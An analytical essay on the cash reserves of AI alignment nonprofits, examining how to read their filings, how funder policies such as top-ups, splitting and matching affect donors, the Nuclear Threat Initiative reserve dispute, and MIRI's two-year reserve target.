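A multi-year grant can make a new organisation look much richer than it is. Suppose a group receives an unconditional three-year grant of $6 million and spends $2 million a year. Its accounts show 24 months of spending ($4 million) left after the first year, 12 months after the second, and nothing after the third. The group had a long runway but never had a reserve, because it had already planned to spend every dollar.

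Fast hiring produces a similar effect. ProPublica's figures for Redwood begin in 2021, when it took in $13.9 million and spent $2.3 million. It ended that year with 59 months of spending. In 2022 it spent $12.8 million, and at that rate the same balance would have lasted 11 months. The AI Futures Project's runway may change as much in its second year. Its 2024 return, the first available on Siviq, shows income of $760,281 and spending of $226,188. Any months in which it was still setting up would have lowered the spending figure.

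METR's figure of 7.9 months probably has the same flaw. ARC completed the spin-off in May 2024, and METR's net assets at the end of the year equal its surplus for the year, so it began the year with no net assets. ProPublica's pay figures show that several of METR's senior staff got about 30% of their 2024 pay from a related organisation, almost certainly ARC. If METR paid its own costs for only about eight months, it was spending about $1 million a month, and its $5.4 million would have lasted a little over five months.

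Some nonprofits also hold money that they intend to pass on. ARC had $7.13 million at the end of 2023, enough for 13.7 months at that year's rate of spending. In 2024, according to its return on Siviq, ARC gave METR $4.48 million as part of the spin-off. Without that money, ARC's 2023 balance would have covered about five months. Five months is a worst case, because some of the $4.48 million may have come from income received in 2024.

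The spin-off then had the opposite effect on ARC's 2024 ratio, making it too low. ARC spent $9.05 million that year, including $4.55 million in grants, nearly all of which was the one-off transfer to METR. Excluding grants, ARC spent $4.50 million, and its $3.30 million would cover 8.8 months instead of 4.4. The higher figure is a better guide to ARC's position, though the spending used to calculate it still includes some of the costs of the evaluation team that left in May. Excluding the $7.26 million that the Future of Life Institute gave to other charities also raises its ratio, from 3.5 months to about 6.

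A group that gives grants can usually cut its spending faster than one that employs researchers, because it can stop making new grants. The Foresight Institute spent $841,411 on payroll in 2024, less than a quarter of its total spending. Its unrestricted funds would have covered that payroll for more than five years. This is an extreme case, since Foresight would still have to pay rent and meet earlier commitments, but it shows that two groups with 15 months of reserves can face very different risks.

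Property is the third common reason for an inflated ratio, but it hardly matters for these organisations. FAR.AI's equipment was worth $111,178, half a percent of its net assets, and ARC's was worth $134. Property matters much more for Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs a campus in Berkeley.

Other assets can be just as hard to spend. Future of Life Institute (2026), the audited accounts for 2025, shows net assets of $4.28 million, all unrestricted. These include $1.58 million of prepaid and other current assets and $1.13 million that related organisations owed the institute. Its cash, less all its liabilities, was about $1.5 million, roughly one month of spending at the 2024 rate. The related organisations may have money to support the institute, however, in which case its accounts understate the group's reserves, just as CLR's balance leaves out money held by its regranting partners.

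### What the filings leave out

The filings are slow to appear. An American charity whose year ends in December has until mid-May to file its return, or mid-November with an extension, and databases take longer to publish it. CLR's trustees approved their 2024 accounts on 29 October 2025, almost ten months after the year ended. The Future of Life Institute was faster, and the audit of its 2025 accounts is dated 16 June 2026. By December 2026 the balances in the table are nearly two years old, and these organisations can triple their spending in one year. Staff may have moved too, since the chief scientist whose salary was about a tenth of Redwood's spending in 2024 now appears on METR's list of technical staff.

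A balance sheet also describes a single day. If a group spends $6 million a year, all from one annual grant, and closes its accounts on 31 December, they would show 12 months of spending if the grant arrived that day and none if it arrived a day later. The group depends equally on its funder in both cases, and a reader with only one year's accounts can't tell which ratio is typical.

An alignment nonprofit's income can vary sharply from year to year. Redwood received $9.4 million in contributions in 2023 but only $9,659 in 2024, when it spent $2.92 million. The summary doesn't explain the drop. Funders may have turned Redwood down, or it may not have asked for more because it still had money. Redwood paid for nearly all of its work that year from savings. Its net assets fell by $1.8 million, less than its $2.9 million loss, so there must have been some other adjustment to the accounts.

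Runway can grow because an organisation has shrunk, so a longer runway is not always a sign of success. Redwood had $8.30 million at the end of 2023, or 7.9 months at that year's rate of spending. A year later it had 26.7 months, largely because it had become a much smaller organisation and cut its spending by 77%. ProPublica's summary of the 2023 return shows that four of its best-paid technical staff left during that year.

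Balance sheets also leave out informal promises. ARC's 4.4 months would be fairly comfortable if a programme officer had told it that a renewal was likely, but an emergency if it had been told that its grant was the last. CLR's trustees go further than most public filings by mentioning money earmarked for CLR elsewhere, but they don't say how much.

The public figures are therefore most useful for catching exaggerated claims. If a nonprofit says it has two years of runway but its latest accounts show six months of unrestricted money, a donor should ask about the other 18 months. Donors can't use the same accounts to work out how close the nonprofit is to running out of money today.

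### Do size, age or funders make a difference?

The four smaller organisations in the table held between 12.8 and 28.3 months of spending, while the four larger ones held between 3.5 and 10.7. These figures use unrestricted funds where known and total net assets otherwise. Grizzle and colleagues found that smaller organisations also tended to hold more months of spending among ordinary American nonprofits.

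Eight organisations provide only weak evidence for this pattern. The months for Redwood and the AI Futures Project may include restricted money, and the pattern might disappear without it. The gap also narrows if grants to others don't count as spending, which puts FAR.AI at 12.9 months and CLR at 13.6. Part of the relationship is arithmetic, because the same balance lasts longer when a group spends less. Redwood would have been among the larger organisations with a short runway in 2023, but a year later it was among the smaller ones with a long runway.

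The number of months of spending held shows no clear pattern by organisation age. METR and the AI Futures Project both have 2024 as their earliest available return, but one had 7.9 months and the other 28.3. The Foresight Institute and the Future of Life Institute, the two oldest organisations in the table, had 14.9 and 3.5 months respectively.

The main funder's effect is even harder to judge because charities don't have to publish their donors' names and some large gifts come through intermediaries. National Philanthropic Trust, the source of FAR.AI's $14.42 million grant, manages charitable accounts for other donors, so its name gives little indication of who chose to give the money. Other cases are clearer, such as the Center for AI Safety, which does research and advocacy. Good Ventures gave it $9.2 million of the $13.0 million in grants that Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc* records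 for 2023 and 2024.

METR is at the other end of the range, with many foundations, pooled funds and individual donors. It refuses money from AI companies and from employees of the leading ones, which protects its independence but also rules out some of the people most likely to replace a lost donor. Its balance was fairly small, which may be because diverse income reduces the need to save, or because METR was a new organisation that had just started paying its own bills. Testing whether groups with more diverse income need to save less would require several years of accounts from a few dozen groups and the names of their donors.

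## How do funders weigh an applicant's runway?

No major funder of AI alignment appears to have published how many months of runway an applicant should have, or how many would be too many. But funders do look at applicants' reserves, and a group that expects a smaller grant because it has reserves has less reason to build them.

### What funders have put in writing

The closest thing to a public rule is in Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals* for AI governance work, which opened in 2024 and lists "appropriate runway" as one sign that a group applying for general support manages its money responsibly. It gives no figure, so an applicant can't tell whether six months would look careless or 24 months excessive. Open Philanthropy typically started a new grantee with $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years. It sometimes offered a "top up" before the grant ended, to expand a project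 that was clearly succeeding rather than to refill its reserves.

Open Philanthropy's 2025 *Request for Proposals* offered grants of $50,000 to $5 million for technical research. Single projects would typically last six months to two years, and existing research nonprofits could apply for general support.

A grant's type probably affects a group's reserves more than the grant's length does. According to Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)*, a group with a restricted grant must return whatever it has not spent or committed by the end date, unless it gets an extension. If it finishes a project $100,000 under budget, it can't keep the difference for a bad year, as it could with general support. Coefficient also typically limits indirect costs to 15% of direct costs for groups other than universities. A project with $1 million of direct costs therefore brings in at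 most $150,000 for rent, accounting and other shared costs, which leaves little to save. Open Philanthropy set a higher bar for general support than for project grants, which made it harder for groups to get money they could keep in reserve.

Even a group that is sure of renewal needs some reserve, because renewals take time. The best public account of the timing comes from Coefficient Giving's farm animal team, which may work differently from its AI teams. According to *The Farm Animal Welfare Grantee Experience*, the team aims to start a renewal investigation at least three months before a grant ends. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* gives one to three months for a typical investigation and four to six for a complex or multi-year commitment. Approval takes another week or two, and the median American nonprofit in 2024 then waited 22 days for payment. If the investigation starts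 three months before the grant ends, the new money arrives about a month late after a three-month investigation and about four months late after a six-month one, though some renewals are faster.

Coefficient Giving has published no limit on its share of a grantee's budget. Open Philanthropy staff once explained that they often avoided providing too large a share, but generally filled gaps they considered important. Resolution describes Coefficient as its only funder so far, which suggests that the funder now applies no firm limit, at least for some groups. In its 2024 governance call, Open Philanthropy offered to share applications with more than 20 other philanthropists, whose giving in the area it expected to exceed $50 million that year. But they turned down most of its recommendations, so an applicant couldn't count on them to reduce its dependence on Open Philanthropy.

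The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) used to take applications through its *SFF Charity Funding Rolling Application*, a form it has since replaced. Charities had to state roughly how much money they already had for their spending plan and what other funding they were applying for, ideally with their chances of getting it. They also had to list any funding that made up more than a quarter of the past year's income or a fifth of their reserves. The form set no ceiling on reserves. Charities named a funding period of at least a year, and SFF assumed that a charity whose request it met in full would not normally ask again for that period.

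At the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), individual evaluators, called recommenders, seem to decide how much an applicant's savings count against it. The recommenders change every round, and SFF warns past grantees that they may not be recommended again. A round takes six to eight months. The total funding is also hard to predict, since SFF estimated that it would distribute $20–40 million across all its 2026 rounds, but the main round alone came to $63 million.

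The Long-Term Future Fund does not appear to have had a public policy on runway either, and its grants were mostly too small to build up a runway. According to EA Funds, which ran it, the fund made more than 820 grants from 2017, worth just under $35 million in total, or about $42,000 each on average. Its successor, EA Funds' Transformative AI Fund, typically gives $10,000 to $150,000 to new projects and leaves established organisations to larger funders.

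### How a top-up can cancel another donor's gift

Suppose a funder tops up each grantee to 18 months of runway. A group that spends $2 million a year and has $1 million would receive $2 million, which brings it to $3 million. If another donor gives the group $500,000 first, the funder gives only $1.5 million, and the group still ends up with $3 million. The funder can give the remaining $500,000 to other grantees, so the donor's gift has in effect gone to them.

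| What happens before the grant | Group's balance | 18-month target | Funder's grant | Balance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $1.0M | $3.0M | $2.0M | $3.0M |
| Another donor gives $500,000 | $1.5M | $3.0M | $1.5M | $3.0M |
| The group saves $200,000 by leaving a post empty | $1.2M | $3.0M | $1.8M | $3.0M |
| The group plans to spend $2.4M a year | $1.0M | $3.6M | $2.6M | $3.6M |

The group gains nothing by saving or finding another donor, but it does gain by planning a bigger budget, which a funder worried about waste would want to discourage.

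GiveWell calls this kind of displacement "funging", because money is fungible. If the funder's other grantees are equally good, the $500,000 does as much good there. But a donor who thinks this group is better than the funder's next choice no longer influences where the money goes, and the group loses its main reason to become less dependent on the funder.

Donors may hide their plans from each other. GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”* describes two hypothetical donors, Alice and Bob, who would each be willing to fill a charity's whole funding gap. If either learns that the other is going to give, they do best by giving elsewhere, so each has a reason to keep quiet and wait. GiveWell prefers that they be honest and pay half each.

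In 2014, a donor privately told GiveWell that they planned to give $1 million to SCI, a charity GiveWell recommended. GiveWell thought SCI should raise $6.3 million, while the donor wanted it to get close to $8.3 million. If GiveWell had taken the full $1 million into account, it would have recommended that much less to its other donors, and SCI would have ended up with about $6.3 million. If the donor had kept quiet until everyone else had given, SCI would have had about $7.3 million. GiveWell chose the midpoint of those two outcomes, $6.8 million, so the donor's $1 million raised SCI's expected total by $500,000.

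There is no public evidence that Coefficient Giving or SFF tops groups up to a fixed number of months, but the effect doesn't depend on a formal rule. It appears, at least in part, whenever a grantmaker gives less because an applicant's bank balance is high. An applicant that tells SFF it will probably get a grant from someone else takes the same risk as the donor who was open with GiveWell.

### Do the remedies work?

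A funder can commit to a set share of a charity's funding gap, whatever other donors do. GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015) calls this "splitting". GiveWell recommended that Good Ventures give its top charities about $44.4 million that year. This was half of the gaps that GiveWell thought worth filling and suitable for individual donors, and it was enough to fill the most valuable gaps ($24.9 million) completely. In a conversation summarised by Open Philanthropy (2016), the economist S. Nageeb Ali thought the approach defensible, noting that it requires no negotiation with individual donors and doesn't discourage them from giving. GiveWell and Good Ventures dropped it in 2016, when Good Ventures began giving from a budget that did not depend on the size of the charities' gaps.

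Splitting works well for a single year but can fail over several. Carl Shulman pointed this out in *Annual 'splitting' of funding gaps can be partial funging* (2016). A gift this year makes next year's gap smaller, and the funder then pays its share of a smaller gap. If the funder pays a share *s* of the remaining gap each year, and whatever is left carries over in full, then after *n* years:

**fraction of the gift displaced = 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ**

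Shulman calculates that a funder covering 50% of a charity's funding gap each year displaces 50% of another donor's gift after one year, 75% after two and 87.5% after three. A gift of $500,000 therefore leaves the charity only $62,500 better off after three years. Gifts for one-off opportunities are displaced much less, because the gap doesn't carry over to the next year. Gifts to reserves are close to the worst case, because a dollar saved is still in the bank when the funder next reviews the charity's finances.

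The larger the share of a nonprofit's funding a funder covers, the more of other donors' gifts it offsets. *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding* argues that Good Ventures' fair share should have been above 80%, not 50%, because it was so much richer than GiveWell's other donors. At 80%, the funder would offset 80% of another donor's gift after one year and 96% after two.

A funder could avoid displacing other donors' gifts by paying a fixed share of a group's yearly spending, regardless of its balance. A donor's $500,000 gift would then not reduce the funder's grant. But the funder would also keep paying groups that already had years of savings. Any rule that fully protects outside gifts has this drawback, so funders have to choose how much displacement to accept to avoid adding to idle savings.

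**Matching grants.** Matching reverses the incentive, because an outside gift brings in more of the funder's money. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* lists broader funding and more independent grantees among the aims of its matching pledges, which it has offered to groups including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Lightcone Infrastructure. Applicants choose the rate, and SFF's algorithm gives more weight to those whose pledges would draw in more outside money. If the group claims the whole pledge and outside dollars are as valuable as SFF's, each dollar of the pledge counts as:

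**1 + 1 ÷ matching rate**

A pledge of $1 for every $1 raised would count double, a pledge of 25 cents would count five times, and a pledge of $4 would count 1.25 times. These are upper limits, since SFF allows for the chance that a group will fail to raise enough, and recommenders may value later dollars less.

Even with matching, a supporter who expects a pledge has reason to wait, because a gift made while SFF is still deciding isn't matched, but one promised earlier and paid after the announcement can qualify. SFF also matches gifts that would have come anyway, so a claimed pledge doesn't prove that the support is new. The incentive to give ends when the matching money runs out. EA Funds reported that donors had used up Open Philanthropy's $3.5 million match for the Long-Term Future Fund by 21 December 2023.

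Matching money is a poor substitute for a reserve, because it falls when donations fall. A group that expects $500,000 in donations and another $500,000 in matching money will be $1 million short if the donations don't come. SFF's pledges also aren't legally binding.

Large funders can agree on how to split a project's cost. EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* describes Lightcone Commons, a new platform on which funders who want to support the same project each pay in proportion to how much they are giving away. If one has $10 million to give and another has $5 million, the first would pay two-thirds and the second one-third. Neither gains by waiting for the other within the round. But this doesn't stop evaluators from deciding that a group needs less because it received a gift before the round.

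A funder can also ask other funders not to cut back. Open Philanthropy asked winners of its Regranting Challenge, which gave money to other grantmaking programmes, to keep their own baseline funding at planned levels. An alignment donor could attach the same request to a gift for reserves, but the main funder would have to agree, and a small donor has little power to make that happen.

A nonprofit can also publish how much it wants to hold in reserve, as Giving What We Can does with its two-year limit. This tells donors whether the group still has room for their money. A published target doesn't stop the main funder from giving less when other donors give more, and may make the reduction more exact, because the funder knows precisely how much to top up. The target works better if the funder also promises not to reduce its grant until the group reaches it. Donors still have to judge whether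 the target is reasonable, and one nuclear security charity's target led to a public dispute.

### Did the Nuclear Threat Initiative hold too much?

In 2023 SoGive, which assesses charities for donors, rated the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) "too rich". NTI works on nuclear and biological threats, and Open Philanthropy had funded its biological work. At the end of 2021 NTI had about $85 million in net assets, enough for roughly 51 months at its spending of about $20 million a year. SoGive's usual limit is 18 months of unrestricted reserves, or $30 million for NTI.

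SoGive chose a limit of 18 months because it found that many charities aim for three or six months and few aim for more than a year. It applies the limit only to money without a planned use. NTI told SoGive that its policy was to hold three to five years of spending, purely in case fundraising failed.

NTI's fundraising staff said on a call that the charity had budgeted conservatively and had money left over. Warren Buffett, a major source of that money, had been willing to let NTI keep it. They also said that nuclear risks had risen, that funding for the field had shrunk and that NTI had spent more than it raised the year before. They would not share a forecast of how NTI might spend the reserve. In a public reply, NTI rejected SoGive's premise and said the assessment contained many errors, but didn't list them. It argued that work on long-term threats needs strong finances.

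SoGive was about 90% confident that NTI's reserves were as high as they looked, but about 65% confident that donors who cared only about the consequences of their gift should therefore not give to NTI. NTI's best argument for its reserves is that its field is shrinking. One reader pointed out that the MacArthur Foundation had stopped funding nuclear work, so lost income would take longer to replace. But with 51 months of reserves, NTI could lose all its income and go more than four years without cutting anything. Funds left over from an earlier project explain why NTI had the money, but they don't show that it needed that much.

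Readers then disagreed about how such a reserve affects a new gift. One said that if NTI's policy were to hold three to five years of spending, it would have to bank another three to five dollars for every dollar it added to its annual spending. Another replied that a charity with large reserves can still spend as much as it raises, and the first agreed that the objection applies only to a growing charity.

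A charity pays this cost once for each increase in spending, as with a two-year target, but a four-year target doubles it. If NTI increased its spending by 10%, from $20 million to $22 million, it would have to add $8 million to its reserve, or 27% of the $30 million it would need that year. NTI would have to put more than half of the year's income into reserves only if its budget grew by more than a third.

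NTI held about $55 million above SoGive's limit, and that money could have paid for other work in the meantime. Investment returns partly make up for the delay. At a 5% return, $85 million would earn about $4.3 million a year, or a fifth of NTI's spending. Whether saving the money is worthwhile depends on how much more useful it would be now than later.

How soon a charity spends a new gift also depends on how its board sets the budget. A reader gave the example of a charity that spends a quarter of its reserves each year and earns 5% on the rest. It would spend 25 cents of a new dollar in the first year, then about 20, 16 and 12 cents, or 72 cents in four years. But if the board ignores donations when it sets the budget, the whole dollar is added to the reserve. NTI refused to provide a forecast, so donors couldn't tell which case better described it, and that refusal was a better reason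 for caution than the ratio alone.

A reader pointed out that a charity could escape SoGive's rating by writing a four-year plan, because the method doesn't count money with a planned use, even if the plan isn't binding. SoGive replied that this had not been a problem so far.

By SoGive's standard, none of the five groups in and around alignment with known unrestricted balances held too much at the end of 2024, since none had more than about 15 months of reserves. A group that reached a two-year reserve target would exceed SoGive's limit unless it had plans for the excess.

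### One-year and multi-year grants

A funder can also give a group more security by promising money for longer. If a group hires a researcher six months into a grant, the length of the grant determines how much of the new salary is certain.

| Grant | Funding left when the researcher starts | When the funder can first stop paying |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 6 months | Month 12 |
| Three years, paid at the start | 30 months | Month 36 |
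| Three years, paid yearly after a review | 6 months, plus 24 if the reviews go well | Month 12 |

OpenAI's *Indirect costs / overhead policy* allows some multi-year grants to be paid annually, with each payment following a "lightweight review of progress". This compromise will probably reassure a recruit more than a one-year grant would.

A group can lose staff when its funding is interrupted, even if the funder eventually renews. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) linked records of American university laboratories to tax and earnings data. Among staff in laboratories with a single main grant from the National Institutes of Health, it compared those whose funding lapsed for more than 30 days with others. A lapse raised the probability of no longer working in the United States by 3 percentage points, a 40% increase. About half of those who stopped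 working there seem to have left permanently.

These laboratories resemble an alignment group with one funder, but their staff belonged to universities that might have been able to move them to other projects. A small nonprofit usually can't do that, so the effect there could be larger. Alignment researchers have good prospects at AI companies, so a lapse in funding might not leave them out of work, but the group would still lose them. The study supports keeping a few months of reserves to cover a late renewal, but it provides little evidence on whether to hold several years' worth.

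Funders have good reasons to keep their commitments short. After FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy paused most new longtermist grants, which are meant to protect humanity's long-term future, while it worked out how selective to be. Open Philanthropy's *We’re no longer “pausing most new longtermist funding commitments”* describes how staff roughly ranked nearly all the grants they had made in the previous 18 months, along with some from FTX-affiliated funders, to see which would have been funded at any given budget. A funder that raises its bar can apply it to renewals at once but must wait for existing multi-year commitments to run out.

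Exit grants offer some of the security of a long grant without the long commitment. When Coefficient's farm animal team decides not to renew a renewable grant, it often pays for one more year at the same level, though it doesn't guarantee this. Open Philanthropy's 2019 *Farm Forward — Exit Grant* was for $166,000, and its 2024 *Crate Free USA — Exit Grant* was for $69,900 over two years. GiveWell's reasoning for such grants in 2015 was that a group that suddenly loses its support may have planned badly because of the funder, and other groups may then hesitate to work with that funder. No equivalent written policy for AI grantees appears to be public.

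Promising exit grants would also be much cheaper than giving every grantee a reserve. Suppose a funder supports 20 groups at $1 million a year each and drops four of them. Giving all 20 a year of reserves in advance would cost $20 million, while giving the four a final year would cost $4 million. But if the funder can no longer pay, all 20 groups lose their income at once and none gets an exit grant.

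## How has the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's two-year reserve worked in practice?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) held no fundraisers between 2019 and 2025 and lived largely on savings for the second half of that time. The savings let it wind down most of its alignment research and become an advocacy and governance group before it knew who would fund the new work. But most of the money came from two cryptocurrency gifts in 2021, and a two-year reserve would probably have run out before the change was complete.

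MIRI is based in Berkeley and began work in 2000. Until about 2022 it mainly did technical research on how to build smarter-than-human AI without a catastrophe. It now argues that nobody should build such AI yet and tries to persuade governments to agree to a halt.

### Yearly fundraisers, 2015 to 2019

MIRI's reserve target has doubled over a decade. For each fundraising year, the table shows the target, the result, and MIRI's year-end net assets divided by that year's spending. The balances up to 2019 come from tax returns in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*.

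| Year | Reserve target | Fundraiser result | Months of spending held |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 12 months | $631,957 from 263 donors | 16 |
| 2016 | 12 months | $589,248 from 251 donors | 21 |
| 2017 | 18 months | about $2.5M | 43 |
| 2018 | Raise next year's costs | $951,817 from 348 donors | 29 |
| 2019 | 15–18 months | $601,120 from about 260 donors | 17 |
| 2025 | 24 months | $3.4M from about 350 donors and a matching grant | 19 |

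In 2015 MIRI's director, Nate Soares, offered donors a list of growth plans and priced the main ones to leave MIRI with a year of runway (Soares 2015). The 2016 appeal closed $160,000 short of its $750,000 target, but later donations that year made up the difference. Two years of runway was then a distant aim. MIRI expected to stop growing if it could reach a budget of $3–4 million and still have two years of runway.

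MIRI (2017) raised the target to 18 months because the organisation had grown, but did not show how it calculated the figure. It also thought it unwise to "bank on unpredictable windfalls". It received a windfall that winter, when cryptocurrency prices were high and its fundraiser brought in about $2.5 million. In 2018, MIRI spent some of the surplus on recruitment workshops, higher salaries and a larger internship programme, bringing its spending for the year to about $3.5 million instead of the planned $2.8 million.

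By 2018 MIRI instead aimed to raise enough each year to pay for the next. MIRI (2018) expected 2019 to cost $4.8 million and had raised $4.3 million by late November, so it asked for $500,000. It raised nearly twice that, and MIRI's *Our 2018 Fundraiser Review* (2019) attributes about 37% of the total to matching schemes.

An organisation that follows this rule exactly always ends the year with next year's budget plus a fixed amount:

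**year-end reserve = next year's budget + a constant cushion**

When the budget grows, income exceeds spending by exactly the amount of the growth, so the cushion beyond one year's costs stays the same in dollars but covers less time. MIRI had about 18 months of reserves in 2018. On a budget of $4.8 million, that is $7.2 million, or one year's costs plus a $2.4 million cushion. If the budget doubled to $9.6 million, the rule would produce a $12 million reserve, enough for only 15 months.

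MIRI's reserve shrank faster than that because it spent $6.05 million in 2019, more than the $4.4 million to $5.5 million it had forecast. It received only about $4.5 million in donations and grants that year. MIRI asked for $1 million, which would give it reserves of 1.25 to 1.5 years, "exactly where we want to be" (MIRI, 2019). It wanted that much in reserve to keep hiring and to be sure it could honour its salary commitments.

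MIRI's 2019 appeal raised $601,120, 40% below its target. *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* (2020) lists possible reasons, including lower cryptocurrency prices, the lack of any gift above $100,000, and MIRI's policy of keeping most of its research private. Several donors had told MIRI that they disagreed with the policy or couldn't judge research without reading it. MIRI still began 2020 with 1.2 to 1.4 years of reserves, so the shortfall did little immediate harm.

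### The gifts that ended the fundraisers

In April 2020 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $7.7 million over two years. With the rest of an earlier grant, this came to $4.38 million a year, or about 60% of MIRI's expected budgets for 2020 and 2021, according to MIRI (2020). Open Philanthropy set the amount by combining the judgements of a committee. In the announcement, MIRI also corrected its estimate of its reserves. It had included a $600,000 grant that it expected from a charity, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, but received only $300,000. The shortfall equalled about two weeks of spending, but the original estimate shows that MIRI's published reserves could include money that nobody had yet promised.

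In December 2020, MIRI announced in *2020 updates and strategy* that its main line of research had "largely failed". It cancelled its winter fundraiser, partly because it had already received strong support and partly because it wanted firmer plans before making its case to donors.

Two more large gifts followed in 2021, both described in MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin*. An anonymous investor gave tokens that MIRI sold for $15.6 million, and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave ether worth $4.4 million. MIRI's net assets rose from $9.6 million at the end of 2020 to $29.6 million at the end of 2021, equal to 52 months of spending.

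The anonymous donor of the $15.6 million allowed MIRI to spend at most $2.5 million of it in each year from 2021 to 2024, and the remaining $5.6 million from 2025. The donor in effect imposed a reserve, because MIRI could not spend the last $5.6 million early, even for a good opportunity.

The timetable also made the gift less useful in an emergency. If every other donor had stopped giving in 2022, MIRI could have drawn only $2.5 million a year from the gift, less than half of what it spent in any of those years. The limit probably never forced MIRI to cut anything. MIRI ended each year from 2022 to 2024 with at least about $9 million in unrestricted money, so it was choosing to save far more than the donor required.

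### What the audited accounts show

MIRI's audited accounts cover the years in which it lived on this money. The 2022 figures below come from MIRI's *Independent Auditor's Report* (2024), the 2023 and 2024 figures from its *Financial Statements* (2025), and the 2025 figures from its *Financial Statements* (2026), which the auditors signed in July.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
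| Spending | $5.36M | $7.08M | $6.48M | $7.66M |
| Donations and grants | $1.60M | $1.20M | $0.60M | $2.29M |
| Investment gain or loss | −$2.14M | +$1.54M | +$1.42M | +$1.79M |
| Total net assets at year end | $23.76M | $19.66M | $15.24M | $12.37M |
| Time-restricted part | $11.09M | $8.59M | $6.09M | $0 |
| Unrestricted part | $12.18M | $10.65M | $8.99M | $12.17M |
| Months covered by total | 53 | 33 | 28 | 19 |
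| Months covered by unrestricted | 27 | 18 | 17 | 19 |

From 2022 to 2024, new donations and grants covered 18% of MIRI's spending. Few nonprofits could run a shortfall that large for three years without layoffs.

MIRI's total net assets fell by $2.9 million in 2025, but its unrestricted net assets rose by $3.2 million because the last of its time-restricted money became free to spend. MIRI was still spending much more than it raised, but a donor who looked only at unrestricted net assets would have thought it was saving.

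The 2024 accounts, by contrast, understate the money MIRI had available. They exclude all restricted funds and show $8.72 million available within a year, or 16 months of spending. But the anonymous donor's last $5.6 million was due to become available in 2025, and by the end of that year no time-restricted money remained. If the whole time-restricted balance counts as available, MIRI had $14.8 million, or 27 months of spending at the 2024 rate.

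MIRI's accounts roughly support the reserve figure it gave donors in 2024. It dropped a fundraiser planned for that year because it projected reserves of $16 million, enough for "just over two years" (MIRI, 2024). The accounts show about $15 million of financial assets. The difference came mainly from spending, which was $6.48 million in the audited accounts for 2024 rather than the $5.6 million MIRI had projected. About $570,000 of the spending was restricted money, nearly all of it for AI Impacts, a separate research group that MIRI housed. MIRI's projection may have left this out.

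The $14.8 million would have lasted slightly less than two years without new income. MIRI spent $7.66 million in 2025, which would have left about $7.1 million, enough for less than 11 months at the $8 million it budgeted for 2026.

At the end of 2025, MIRI had $11.95 million available within a year. That would cover 18.7 months at its 2025 rate of spending, or 17.9 months at the rate in its 2026 budget. Both figures are about half a year below its two-year target.

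### How much came from the stock market

MIRI keeps most of its reserve in investments, which made up $9.3 million of the $11.95 million total at the end of 2025. MIRI describes these investments as a broad mix of American and foreign stocks and bonds, though the accounts class them all as equities. In 2023 and 2024 the investments earned more than MIRI received in donations and grants. MIRI gave strong markets as one of two reasons it still had two years of reserves at the end of 2024.

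MIRI lost $2.1 million on its investments in 2022, equal to almost five months of that year's spending. Over the four years to 2025, it gained about $2.6 million in total, or four months of spending at the 2025 rate.

A group that expects to need its reserve within two years would normally avoid this much risk, since it may not have time to wait for a recovery. The risk is greater for MIRI because its donors' wealth also depends on volatile markets. In 2022 share prices and cryptocurrency fell together, and FTX collapsed in November. If MIRI had been short of money that winter, it would have had to sell at a loss as donors were becoming poorer. It had enough net assets to cover more than four years of spending, so it could wait. At the end of 2025, a 20% fall in its investments would have shortened its runway by about three months.

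### The 2025 target and the gifts of 2026

MIRI's first fundraiser in six years opened in late 2025 with a target that MIRI (2025) worked out in public. The median forecast for 2026 spending was $8 million, and MIRI expected to have $10 million left at the end of 2025 if it raised nothing more:

**2 × $8M − $10M = $6M**

SFF had promised to match the first $1.6 million, so MIRI needed $4.4 million from other donors. About $1.8 million of the $6 million gap came from planned growth, since two years at MIRI's expected 2025 spending of $7.1 million would have cost only $14.2 million. Reaching the stretch target of $10 million would have given MIRI $20 million, enough for two years at the $10 million a year it thought it might spend if it grew quickly.

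MIRI said it wanted two years of reserves so that it could hire with more confidence, start teams and projects that take a long time to pay off, and keep fundraising from crowding out other work. These are sensible reasons for a substantial reserve, but they don't explain why MIRI chose two years instead of the 15 to 18 months it had wanted in 2019. The formula for replacing lost income gives some support for the higher figure. If MIRI expected to lose nearly all its old donors when it changed its work, and to take two years to replace them, it would need about two years of reserves.

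Donors gave $1.8 million, including $1.3 million on or after Christmas Day, and SFF's match brought the total to $3.4 million. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), an anonymous donor then offered $2.9 million in January 2026 to complete the original target, and Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million shortly afterwards.

| Money added | Reserves | Months at $8M a year |
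|---|---|---|
| Expected at the end of 2025 | $10.0M | 15 |
| $1.8M from donors in the fundraiser | $11.8M | 18 |
| $1.6M match from SFF | $13.4M | 20 |
| $2.9M from an anonymous donor | $16.3M | 24 |
| $10M from Moskovitz | $26.3M | 39 |

The table does not include what MIRI spent in early 2026. The audited balance of $11.95 million is close to the figure in the second row. SFF's match seems to have arrived after 2025 ended, since MIRI recorded only $2.29 million in donations and grants that year.

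MIRI announced that it had "roughly tripled" its reserves, but starting from $10 million, the increase was closer to 2.6 times. The $2.9 million gift was enough to bring MIRI to its target, so all of Moskovitz's $10 million was above the target. For a while, MIRI probably had more than the BBB Wise Giving Alliance's ceiling of three years' spending, which would be $24 million on an $8 million budget.

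MIRI aims to hold "at least" two years of reserves. It doesn't appear to have published a maximum or promised, as Giving What We Can has, to pass on any excess. The surplus could disappear within a year. If MIRI spends $10 million in 2026 and receives nothing else, it will start 2027 with about $16 million, less than 20 months of spending at that rate.

No later figure for MIRI's reserves appears to be public. MIRI has since launched AI StopWatch, a channel for AI news and analysis, and given away 1,000 copies of its book, but its updates do not mention a new fundraiser.

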